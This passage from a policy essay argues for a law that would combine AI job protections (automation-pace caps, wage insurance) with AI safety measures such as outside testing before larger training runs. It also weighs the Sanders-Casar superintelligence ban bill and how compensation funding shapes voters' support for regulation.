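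The companies have no reason to offer the opposite deal, so safety advocates are more likely to be left with nothing. The White House has already proposed something similar on a smaller scale. Its AI framework would give actors the protection they want against unauthorised digital copies of their voice and likeness, but it leaves out protections for workplace safety and against discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*.

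Unions have a selfish reason to refuse such an offer. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 won a rule that studios may not use AI to replace writers. Such a rule costs employers more every year as AI gets cheaper and better, so they will fight harder to drop it at each contract renewal. Slower AI research would make such rules easier to keep. The unions that accepted lower tariffs in 1962 in return for a promise of aid had no way to enforce it.

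### A law that served both aims

Hardly any single rule does much to both protect jobs and keep AI under control, apart from small ones such as requiring a human engineer to approve changes to a developer's safety systems. A law with both aims would therefore need two parts. One would require developers to pass outside tests before training a larger model or giving a new model more freedom inside the company. The other would require employers to tell workers before buying an AI system that could replace them, limit for a few years how fast one employer could automate, and provide wage insurance.

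*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would do more to protect jobs than its sponsors advertise. It defines superintelligence to include AI that can match people's cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Such an AI could also replace a broad range of office workers, so if the ban held, it would save more jobs than all the protective measures passed so far. But the definition may also cover systems already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which it said might count as artificial general intelligence. A limit based on the computing power used in training would be easier to enforce, though it would need regular revision as developers learned to get more from the same chips.

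The source of compensation can also affect voters' support for AI safety rules. In June 2026 Sanders proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. Paying everyone would cost about $340 billion a year, and the companies would have to grow enormously to provide it. Voters would then lose income whenever a regulator slowed the companies down. Funding wage insurance from general taxes would avoid giving displaced workers a financial stake in faster research.

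The research limits and the wage insurance should have no expiry date. Congress let aid for workers displaced by trade lapse in 2022 by failing to renew it, and a research limit that needed renewal would lapse just as easily. The cap on the pace of automation should expire, since its purpose is to give people time to move.

Such a law might even keep the electricians' support, because crews could go on building data centres while testers examined the models. But the finished data centres would hold a growing stock of chips, so a developer that won a repeal could begin a much larger training run the same week.
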